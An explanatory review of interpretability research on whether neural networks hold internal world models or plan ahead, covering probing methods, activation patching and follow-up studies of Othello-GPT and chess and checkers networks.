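# How early claims about world models and planning inside neural networks have held up under follow-up studies

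## What these claims say and how they can be tested

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numerical settings, which an automatic training process tunes until the program does some task well. Nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows, and inspecting the settings does not reveal it, so interpretability researchers try to recover it. Since 2022, several much-cited interpretability papers have reported that networks do more than match patterns in their training data. According to these papers, networks hold an internal model of a game board, a map or a physical system, or work out future moves or words before producing the current one. Later studies have re-examined these claims with other tools and on other networks. Whether an original result held up often depends on exactly what it claimed.

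### A counter on five squares

A counter starts on square 3 of a strip of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. Each move in a list shifts it one square left or right, and no move may take it off the strip. A network is trained only on such lists and learns to predict the next move. After "right, right" the counter is on square 5, so only "left" can follow. To avoid illegal moves, the network must distinguish lists that leave the counter at an end of the strip from lists that do not. It might do this by memorising the lists, or its internal numbers might encode the counter's square. If it uses that encoding to make its predictions, it has a world model, which is an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data.

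*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets out criteria for using the term. It defines a network as containing a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, turns the network's internal numbers into a simplified description of the world behind the input. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might turn camera images into motor commands, and its world model would be an intermediate representation of its place on a floor plan. Accurate predictions alone are not enough, since a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly. A network that represents only the present state can qualify, even if it cannot simulate actions.

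Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the same description directly from the input. The strip fails this condition because the counter's square is just a weighted sum of the input, with +1 for every right and −1 for every left. Finding the square inside the network would therefore be little evidence of what training had achieved. The same problem can arise with real data. By a theorem of the mathematician Floris Takens, a long enough run of single measurements from a moving system usually contains a full copy of the system's state before any network processes it. The model should also be "emergent", meaning that the required output does not already contain it, as it would if the network's task were to name the square.

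Look-ahead is the separate claim that the network computes on future states or moves before choosing its present output. If a prize sits at one end of the strip and the network picks the moves, a network that looks ahead would work out where the counter will stand a move or two later and use the result to choose its current move. A network with the rule "prize on the right, go right" would make the same moves without computing any future position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for chess, where a network may favour a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) purely because of the geometry of the current position.

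Planning is a stronger claim still. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give two conditions for it in language models. A representation of a future word or idea must cause the model to produce it later, and must also cause the model to produce the words that prepare for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may well form at "Texas" and cause the later "Austin". This counts as planning only if the representation also causes the "is" in between, which is unlikely, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was. Being able to predict a model's future output does not show that it plans either. The outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 are easy to predict, but producing them does not require a plan.

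### Reading and changing a network's internal numbers

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, usually in layers that each work on the previous layer's results. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the counter's square, from those activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe, often a tiny neural network, can combine them in more complicated ways. If a probe succeeds, the property is decodable, whether or not the network uses it.

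To test whether a network uses the information it stores, researchers intervene by changing the activations during a run and measuring how the output changes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a simple intervention. They took the direction that a linear probe associates with a property and added a multiple of it to the activations, x′ = x + αp, where x is the original activations, p the direction and α a scaling factor. On the strip, the same method would push the activations from "square 3" towards "square 5". If the network then stops predicting "right", even though the list it read still ends on square 3, it was using the stored square.

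Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the sentences "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating this across the model gives a map of where such information is. The map doesn't show information that the two sentences share, such as the fact that both are in English, because patching doesn't change it.

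The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a correct run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce the behaviour on its own, disabling one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it plays no part.

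A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable thing. Researchers use an auxiliary model to separate features out, because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things. One kind of auxiliary model, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of candidate directions, with only a few active at any time. A transcoder works similarly, but learns to predict the output of part of the network from that part's input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and can then set it to zero or amplify it to see what it does.

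### Five parts of a claim

"The network has a model of the strip" bundles several statements together:

1. The counter's square is decodable from the activations.
2. The information has the stated form, say a single direction along which squares 1 to 5 lie in order.
3. The network uses the information to predict moves.
4. The network computes the information by the stated algorithm, say by adding one for each right and subtracting one for each left.
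5. All of this holds beyond the inputs and networks in the experiment.

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence. A network could store the square without using it. It could use the square but compute it by recognising familiar stretches of moves. Or it could add and subtract correctly on lists of ten moves but fail on lists of fifty.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses chatbots that refuse harmful requests as an example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes the refusals, then the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. This still doesn't establish that the experimenter has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist against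 new methods of bypassing refusal.

Showing which algorithm a network runs is harder than it may seem, even after showing that the network uses a particular piece of information. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that patching one place at a time can leave rival mechanisms indistinguishable. If one component feeds another, patching the first makes the second recompute to match, while patching the second leaves the first at its old value. Neither test shows what happens when the two change independently, which may be the only case where rival mechanisms differ. For idealised straight-line connections, single-place patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the class of mechanisms they consider when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five.

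The blind spot does not always matter in practice. Kadu and colleagues also ran the missing interventions on a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Changing the upstream component altered the downstream component's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory.

Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the range of prompts tested. Li and colleagues call a world model "local" if it works only for some situations, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have local world models at best.

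### Why a high probe score can mislead

Most early claims about world models begin with a probe. Researchers studying language had found the weaknesses of probes before the claims about game boards and maps appeared.

One weakness is that the probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the nonlinear probe and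 26.0 for the linear one, although the two did almost equally well on the real task. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

This is a good reason to trust a linear probe's success more than a nonlinear one's. It does not show that the information is linear, since a network may store something in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control gives each word one fixed label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore rewards pure memorising and looks little like language. Even so, selectivity is still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as one.

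Untrained networks can also score well when probed. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed a network whose settings were still random. It scored within 3 percentage points of their best trained network at labelling parts of speech, and within 8 on a harder grammatical labelling task. The random network passed along enough information about neighbouring words for the probe to memorise combinations of words and their labels. When the probe was trained on only 1% of the data, it could no longer do this, and the untrained network scored below every trained one.

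Features have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to about 7 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In many cases, a common automatic score for how well a description fits a feature was similar for both. But features from the randomised models tended to respond to one particular word or word fragment and, unlike those from the trained models, did not become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues caution against applying the result to board games, where earlier work found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

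A network may also not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense about as well as they did from networks trained on mixed tenses. For one design, accuracy was 82.8% against 82.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. But in an artificial task with strings of letters, networks trained from scratch also encoded whether a "c" occurred, even where the letter had been scattered at random.

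*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether the language model BERT uses a property by deleting information about it. They repeatedly trained linear probes on BERT's final activations and removed the directions the probes relied on, until no linear probe could find the property. Deleting broad parts of speech, which a probe had identified with 92.3% accuracy, cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%; deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the word to predict was hidden from BERT, the same deletion still reduced accuracy by less than one point. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance to the model.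 Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, which an experiment on the final layer would miss.

### Floor and headroom

Even a sound probe leaves the question of what its score is worth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every score between two reference points. The floor is the score that simple, declared properties of the input already allow. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

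U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the strip example, the counter must be on square 2 or 4 after an odd number of moves, and on 1, 3 or 5 after an even number. If every legal move is equally likely, someone who knows only how many moves are on the list can name the square correctly half the time, so the floor is 0.5. The ceiling is 1 because the full list determines the square. A probe that is right 60% of the time has a U of 0.2, and one that is right 90% of the time has a U of 0.8. A probe below the floor has a negative U.

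Garg's examples show how much raw scores can mislead. On two sets of data from single cells, probes of the same biological model recovered nearly equal shares of the headroom, 57% and 52%, even though their raw scores were 0.81 and 0.57. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13. The correction can also make a high score less impressive. Published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations score 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that sees only the text of the conversation scores 0.92 to 0.98. Other claims hold up after the correction. Probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, score 0.97 where the text alone gives 0.49, a U of 0.94. Garg also re-scored probes for the Othello board and for the location of places, and both had mixed results.

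U depends on the choice of floor. If the baseline for the strip includes the count of rights minus lefts, the floor rises to 1, leaving no headroom. Garg therefore recommends declaring the baseline before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several baselines when no single one is obvious. For the published language-model probes, Garg sets the ceiling to 1, which makes U approximate. U also doesn't measure whether the network uses the information that the probe finds, which only an intervention can test.

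### Four outcomes and the choice of cases

Follow-up studies can confirm, revise, narrow or overturn an early claim. They confirm it if they reproduce it as stated. They revise it if they show that the effect is real but the first description of it was wrong. For example, a network thought to store the counter's square may turn out to keep separate counts of lefts and rights. They narrow the claim if they show that it holds for fewer models or inputs, or in a weaker sense, than the first paper stated or implied. They overturn it if they show that it is false or that something else completely explains the result. One paper can have several of these outcomes, because later work may affect each of the five parts of its claim differently.

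Each case below has a striking first claim and at least one later study that tested it. Some of the first claims are sceptical ones, that a network lacks the model its good predictions suggest. The cases are not a random sample. Much-discussed claims attract more follow-up, and claims that nobody has retested can't be counted, so the share of first results that changed among these cases may differ from the share in the field as a whole.

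## Othello: a board that seemed nonlinear and proved linear

The standard example of a world model in a neural network comes from Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to continue lists of Othello moves and found that its activations encoded the whole board, although its training data contained only moves. Follow-up studies have confirmed this finding but shown that the original paper misdescribed how the network stores the board.

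### The game and the network

Othello starts with two discs of each colour in the four centre squares. Black and White then take turns placing discs on empty squares, with Black going first. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. Discs never leave the board. The player with more discs at the end wins.

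The moves determine the board, but the colour of a disc can depend on much of the game's history, because a move can flip discs several squares away and the same disc may flip many times. A weighted sum of the moves can show which squares are occupied, but generally not the colours of the discs. Othello therefore avoids the weakness of the counter on a strip, whose position was a weighted sum of the moves.

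Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only to predict the next move in a game of Othello. The network, which became known as Othello-GPT, started from random settings and had 8 layers, with 512 activations per layer for each move. They represented each game as a sentence with a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4 or that there was a board at all.

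Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on four-fifths of about 140,000 games by human players, the "championship" data, and held back the rest for testing. They trained the other version on 20 million "synthetic" games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. The synthetic version's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had just memorised games, they removed from the synthetic training data every game that opened with C4, one of the four possible first moves. The retrained network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

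### The first probes and the first edits

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activations of one layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. Linear probes did better, but their error rate never fell below 20% and was only modestly lower on the trained network than on an untrained one.

Nonlinear probes with two layers did far better. On the seventh layer of the synthetic version, their error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on the same layer of an untrained network. A probe that detects which squares are occupied but guesses the colours would score about the same as the second figure, since 53% of squares are occupied and it would get half of those wrong. The comparison makes it unlikely that the nonlinear probes were computing the board from a record of the moves, because they should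 then have done well on the untrained network too. On the championship version, the lowest error rate was 9.4%.

To test whether the network used its internal board, Li and colleagues edited that board. They chose one disc to change in a game in progress, say from white to black. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe gave the new colour for that square, then let the network continue its computation. Later layers partly undid the change, so the researchers repeated the adjustment at each later layer. They then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board.

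They scored each of 1,000 cases by counting the illegal moves that the network predicted and the legal moves that it missed. Judged against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.23 errors without the edit and 0.22 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the edit reduced the average from 1.76 to 0.18. This second test addresses the possibility that the network stores only some memory of the move sequence, which the probe translates into a board. No legal sequence could have led to these boards, yet the network still predicted moves that were legal on them.

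When linear probes guided the same kind of edit, the results were worse than with no edit. Li and colleagues concluded from this and the probe scores that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and theirs instead of black and white

That conclusion mattered beyond Othello because many interpretability methods assume that networks store properties as directions in activation space, and Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) reports that Chris Olah predicted the nonlinear probe was doing extra computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

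Nanda settled the question in about 20 hours of work on the released synthetic network. He noticed that some of its units were active on every other move. One unit in layer 5 responded to white on D1 together with black on E2 when Black was to move, and to the opposite colours when White was to move. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it is black or white. The network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so it can use one set of "mine" and "theirs" computations for both.

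The first two moves of a game show the difference between the labellings. At the start, D5 and E4 are black, and D4 and E5 are white. Black opens at D3, trapping the white disc on D4 against D5 and turning it black. White replies at C3, trapping the same disc against E5 and turning it white again. Nothing happens to D5. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", the two squares go through these states:

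| Position | Next to move | D5 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | black, mine (+1) | white, theirs (−1) |
| After Black plays D3 | White | black, theirs (−1) | black, theirs (−1) |
| After White plays C3 | Black | black, mine (+1) | white, theirs (−1) |

D5 stays black throughout, but its stored value switches between +1 and −1 with every turn, so a linear probe for "black" on D5 would have to give the same answer for both values. D4's stored value stays the same even though the square changes colour twice.

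Knowing whose turn it is does not rescue the linear probe. Let m be the stored value for a square with a disc on it, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form

score = a·m + b·t + c

and call the disc black if the score is above some threshold. There are two ways for the disc to be black: m and t are both +1, or both −1. The scores in these two cases are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. In the two white cases the scores are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. Both black scores therefore can't be above the threshold while both white scores are below it, whatever the values of a, b and c.

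A small nonlinear probe does not have this difficulty, and Nanda guessed that the original one had learned to read m and t separately and combine them. Conversely, if the network instead stored black and white as directions, a linear probe for "mine" would fail.

Nanda first trained linear probes only on positions with Black to move, where "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, and they were almost perfectly accurate. The probes also worked fairly well with White to move once he swapped their answers, and the directions he found for the two players' turns were nearly exact opposites. He then edited single squares by reversing the activations along one of these directions, and the predicted moves changed roughly as they should. He called these edits the weakest part of the work because he had tried only a handful of positions and some edits needed adjustment.

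*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg) tested the idea systematically. Linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy with the labels black, white and empty, but 99.6% with the labels mine, yours and empty. The best nonlinear probe for the original labels reached 98.7%. Some parts of the network also drew information only from every other move, which is consistent with the network handling the two players' moves separately.

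To edit the stored board, they added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at every layer, on 1,000 test cases. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 left by the original nonlinear method. They also removed a disc from the stored board, which the original paper had not tried. This reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

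The relabelling probably also explains why the first edits worked despite the wrong description. Making a disc "black" means making it "mine" on black's turn and "theirs" on white's. Small adjustments guided by a nonlinear probe could find the right direction for the turn in question. A linear black/white probe has only one fixed direction, which can't be right for both players' turns.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg write that their results do not contradict the original paper, and draw a lesson about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which property the researcher looks for. In their example, a network that computes gravity stores the square of the distance between two objects. It therefore represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly and distance itself nonlinearly.

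### How much of the score comes from tracking flips

Othello is difficult mostly because discs flip, but a system that ignored the flips would still get many squares right. Garg used the floor and headroom method to measure how many. His most informative floor uses three facts about each square: whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how long ago. These facts describe the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. A model trained on them alone labels 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, and 81% as mine, theirs or empty. On squares with discs, its accuracy is only about 64%.

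The ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves fully determine the board. The headroom above the first floor is therefore 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, and a probe can gain it only by reading something about flips. Garg trained new probes on the released network and obtained these scores:

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
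| Black/white/empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine/theirs/empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear black/white probe is 74% accurate, which is better than the 46% expected by chance but worse than the 80% achieved by a list of who played where. As a share of the headroom above that list, its score is (0.74 − 0.80) / 0.20 = −0.30, while the nonlinear probe's is (0.89 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.45. The linear mine/theirs probe recovers nearly all the headroom, which is good evidence that the network's activations reflect the flips in linear form.

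The 45% figure understates how well the original nonlinear probe did. That probe was right 98.3% of the time, which against the same floor is (0.983 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 92% of the headroom, although the two sets of test positions were not identical. Garg trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies had used, and describes his accuracies as lower bounds. His result may therefore reflect how much data a probe needs to learn the black/white labels more than how much information the activations contain. The linear mine/theirs probe reached 99% with the smaller training set.

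The original linear probes don't gain much from the same allowance. Their best accuracy was 79.6%, which is still no better than the floor.

If the floor uses only the number of moves played and the position of the square, it drops to 0.62, and even the linear black/white probe recovers 33% of the headroom. The linear mine/theirs probe's share rises only slightly, from 92% to 96%. Garg notes that a floor that included a rough method of guessing flips would be higher than 0.80 and would lower every probe's share of the headroom.

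### One board or 192 separate directions

The linear description leaves the network with 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Nothing in it relates "D4 is mine" to "D5 is mine" or to "D4 is empty". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such relations with a probe made of reusable parts. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It also learns to turn the network's activations into a table of numbers, B, which records which squares are in which states. The score for a given square and state is

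score = rᵀ B f

so the probe has to use the same "mine" vector for every square on the board, and the same D4 vector for all three states.

This restricted probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, and it reached 99% accuracy with only 57.5% as many adjustable settings as the ordinary linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a generic method gave only 85% accuracy, so the saving comes from the division into squares and states, not just from redundancy. Lee and colleagues could also nearly reconstruct the separately trained linear probes from the parts of the new one. When they used the new probe to edit the network's internal representation of the board, the network's predictions matched the altered board with almost no errors, even after several edits at once.

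The square vectors reflect the layout of the board. For a typical square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a probe of the same design on artificial activations, in which every combination of square and state had a random direction. Distance explained 24% of the variation there, so the probe's design and the patterns of real Othello positions produce some of the layout by themselves, but less than half of it.

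Lee and colleagues show that the network's 192 directions can be broken down into separate square and state vectors. They leave open whether the network uses this breakdown in its computation.

### Other networks and other games

Nanda and Garg both studied the network released with the original paper, so their agreement could in principle reflect an accident of one training run. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained new networks of the same size on standard Othello and on variants of it. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and the rule for legal moves also differs. Linear mine/yours/empty probes read the board accurately in every game.

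Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on standard Othello and a variant at once. In these networks, a direction learned from standard Othello could edit the variant's board almost as well as one learned from the variant itself. Another test kept the standard rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the scrambled and unscrambled games had a similarity of only about 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of the whole space, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. The relations between squares and states were therefore nearly the same in both games.

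Smaller networks and other designs give similar results. Dean Hazineh and colleagues found linear board representations in 2023 even in a single-layer transformer, and clearer ones in deeper networks, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, among them GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models' board features were highly similar, with up to 99% accuracy when they matched features without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. Their study widens the range of networks tested, but similarity between models is a less direct test than editing the representation, because two models could share a representation that neither uses.

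In the original study, the board was harder to recover from the network trained on human championship games than from the one trained on synthetic games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the linear methods also worked poorly on the championship network. Clear world models might therefore form only when a network trains on huge numbers of random games. Karvonen suspected instead that the championship dataset was too small, and tested this on chess, where millions of human games are available. He trained networks on 16 million of these games, written as text, to predict one character at a time.

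Linear probes on the larger of Karvonen's chess networks identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the activations to delete a piece that the network was about to move. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on the board with that piece missing, mostly because it kept moving the piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit was less precise than in Othello and made some neighbouring pawns less distinct in the activations.

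The chess result supports the claim that networks form and use a representation of the board when they learn from human games. It supports the mine/theirs encoding less strongly, because Karvonen trained separate probes on White's and Black's turns. With the turn fixed, a linear probe would succeed whether the network stored a piece as "white" or as "mine".

The evidence from checkers is the weakest. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained one network on 22,607 human games and another on 16 million random ones. Linear mine/yours probes were more accurate on the trained networks than on untrained ones, but stayed below 90%. Probes read the board about as well from the network trained on random games as from the one trained on human games, even though the former generated very few valid games. Joshi and colleagues made no edits to test whether the networks used the board information,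 and they describe their result as a "hint" of a world model.

### What was confirmed and what was revised

Follow-up work has confirmed two of the original findings, that probes can decode the board from Othello-GPT's activations and that the model uses this information to predict moves. The evidence for both is stronger than it was in 2022 because a simple linear probe can replace the nonlinear one, and adding a single direction can replace the many small adjustments once used to change the model's internal board.

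The claim that the model represents the board nonlinearly needed revision. Li and colleagues were right that the black/white labels are nonlinear in the activations, but this reflects the choice of labels. Wattenberg, who had expected a nonlinear representation, later co-authored the paper that established the linear one. The tensor product probes refine the linear account without contradicting it.

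The result has also held in other networks, with the strongest evidence coming from newly trained Othello networks and from chess. The small championship data set remains an exception, and no one has yet tested the result in checkers by intervention. Li and colleagues did not explain how the network computes a board from a list of moves, so that question remains open even where the board itself has been confirmed.

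## Othello: how the board is computed and whether it behaves like a model of the game

The first studies of Othello-GPT did not establish how the network turns a list of moves into a board. They also did not establish whether the stored board acts as one consistent state, so that two lists of moves leading to the same position produce the same predictions. Later studies suggest that the network builds much of the board from small, local rules. The stored board is highly consistent in the network trained on random games, but not in the one trained on human games.

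### Local rules instead of a replay

A person would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers, has too few layers to do this in a long game. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even for previous moves. If the fifth layer completes the board at move 19, the sixth layer is the first that can use it at move 20. Each replayed move would therefore require at least one more layer, and a game can last 60 moves.

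In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues studied how the network computes the board and found units that follow if–then rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one of them, a second-layer unit that becomes active if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The unit then pushes the stored values of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This fits a move at A4 that traps discs along that line, because the trapped discs now belong to the opponent of whoever moves next.

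The rule checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns the discs, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers have to correct. It also applies only to those squares, so the same arrangement one line over does not activate the unit.

Lin and colleagues found a second group of units that detect when a move is legal. They counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make some move legal, and units in the fifth to seventh layers detected 75.2% of these with almost no errors. Switching such units off mostly affected the corresponding move, but its probability fell by only about 1.5% on average. Their best guess was that the network uses a "bag" of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

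In their paper on rule-based neurons, Aditya Singh and colleagues searched for such units automatically. For each unit, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts the unit's activity from at most four yes/no questions about the board, the last move and the discs just flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 units. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced the activity of well-explained units with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they used each unit's average activity instead.

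They also tested whether individual units behave as their trees describe. For each square, they picked two arrangements that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the units that, according to their trees, respond to the first arrangement. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 when only the first arrangement made it legal, and by 0.031 when only the second did.

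Large drops in probability separated the targeted positions from the controls more clearly. Outside the central sixteen squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted positions and 0.76% of the control positions. But in about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved. They mention circuits described by Jim Maar in 2025, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow rules of this kind.

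The network appears to keep only one linear copy of the board. Singh and colleagues trained probes that read the board from the sixth layer with 99.4% accuracy, then deleted the directions those probes used. New probes trained on what remained were right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three labels.

### Nine features out of 180

In 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder, which finds features automatically, would recover any separate directions that represent the board. Linear probes could accurately identify 180 combinations of a square and its contents, but only 9 of the autoencoder's features could accurately identify one, and all 9 detected whether a square was empty, not the colour of a disc.

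Huben later raised the count to 33 by using earlier layers and changing the autoencoder's design. His network, trained on 640,000 games, was much weaker than the original and predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time. But another team reported very similar results on the original network, so the weaker training does not explain the shortfall.

Newer autoencoders do better, but their results vary widely. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) compared eight designs on a single network, with roughly the same number of active features in each. Their scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938 on a scale from 0 to 1. This spread suggests that the 9-of-180 result is due more to the method than to the network failing to represent the board.

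An autoencoder may also find features for combinations of squares where a researcher expects features for single squares. Huben found a feature that became active when five squares in a line were all white. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) counts this as an advantage, reporting that autoencoders give a better view of features built from several parts, while linear probes mainly detect what is useful for classification.

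### Same board, same future

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because nearly every column still has space.

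They therefore use two tests that compare whole continuations of a game. In the example of the counter on a strip of five squares, "right, right, left" and "left, right, right" both take the counter from square 3 to square 4. The compression test checks whether a network accepts the same continuations after both lists, as a network with a consistent model should.

The distinction test uses lists that lead to different states. A counter on square 3 and one on square 4 can both move left or right next, so a single move does not distinguish them. But "right, right" is legal only from square 3, so a network that tracks the counter should accept that continuation from square 3 and reject it from square 4.

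A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which was 1% for Othello. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of games that had reached the same board. If the network accepted any of them after one game but not the other, the pair scored 0. The distinction test has two scores, based on the shortest continuations that are legal from one board but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of true distinctions that the network makes.

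| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic network scores nearly perfectly on all three measures, but the championship network does not treat different openings that reach the same board as equivalent.

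The championship network scored zero on the compression test partly because the test is strict. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a network that imitates them may give many legal moves a probability near the test's 1% cutoff. If it gives a move 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after another, it fails for that pair of games.

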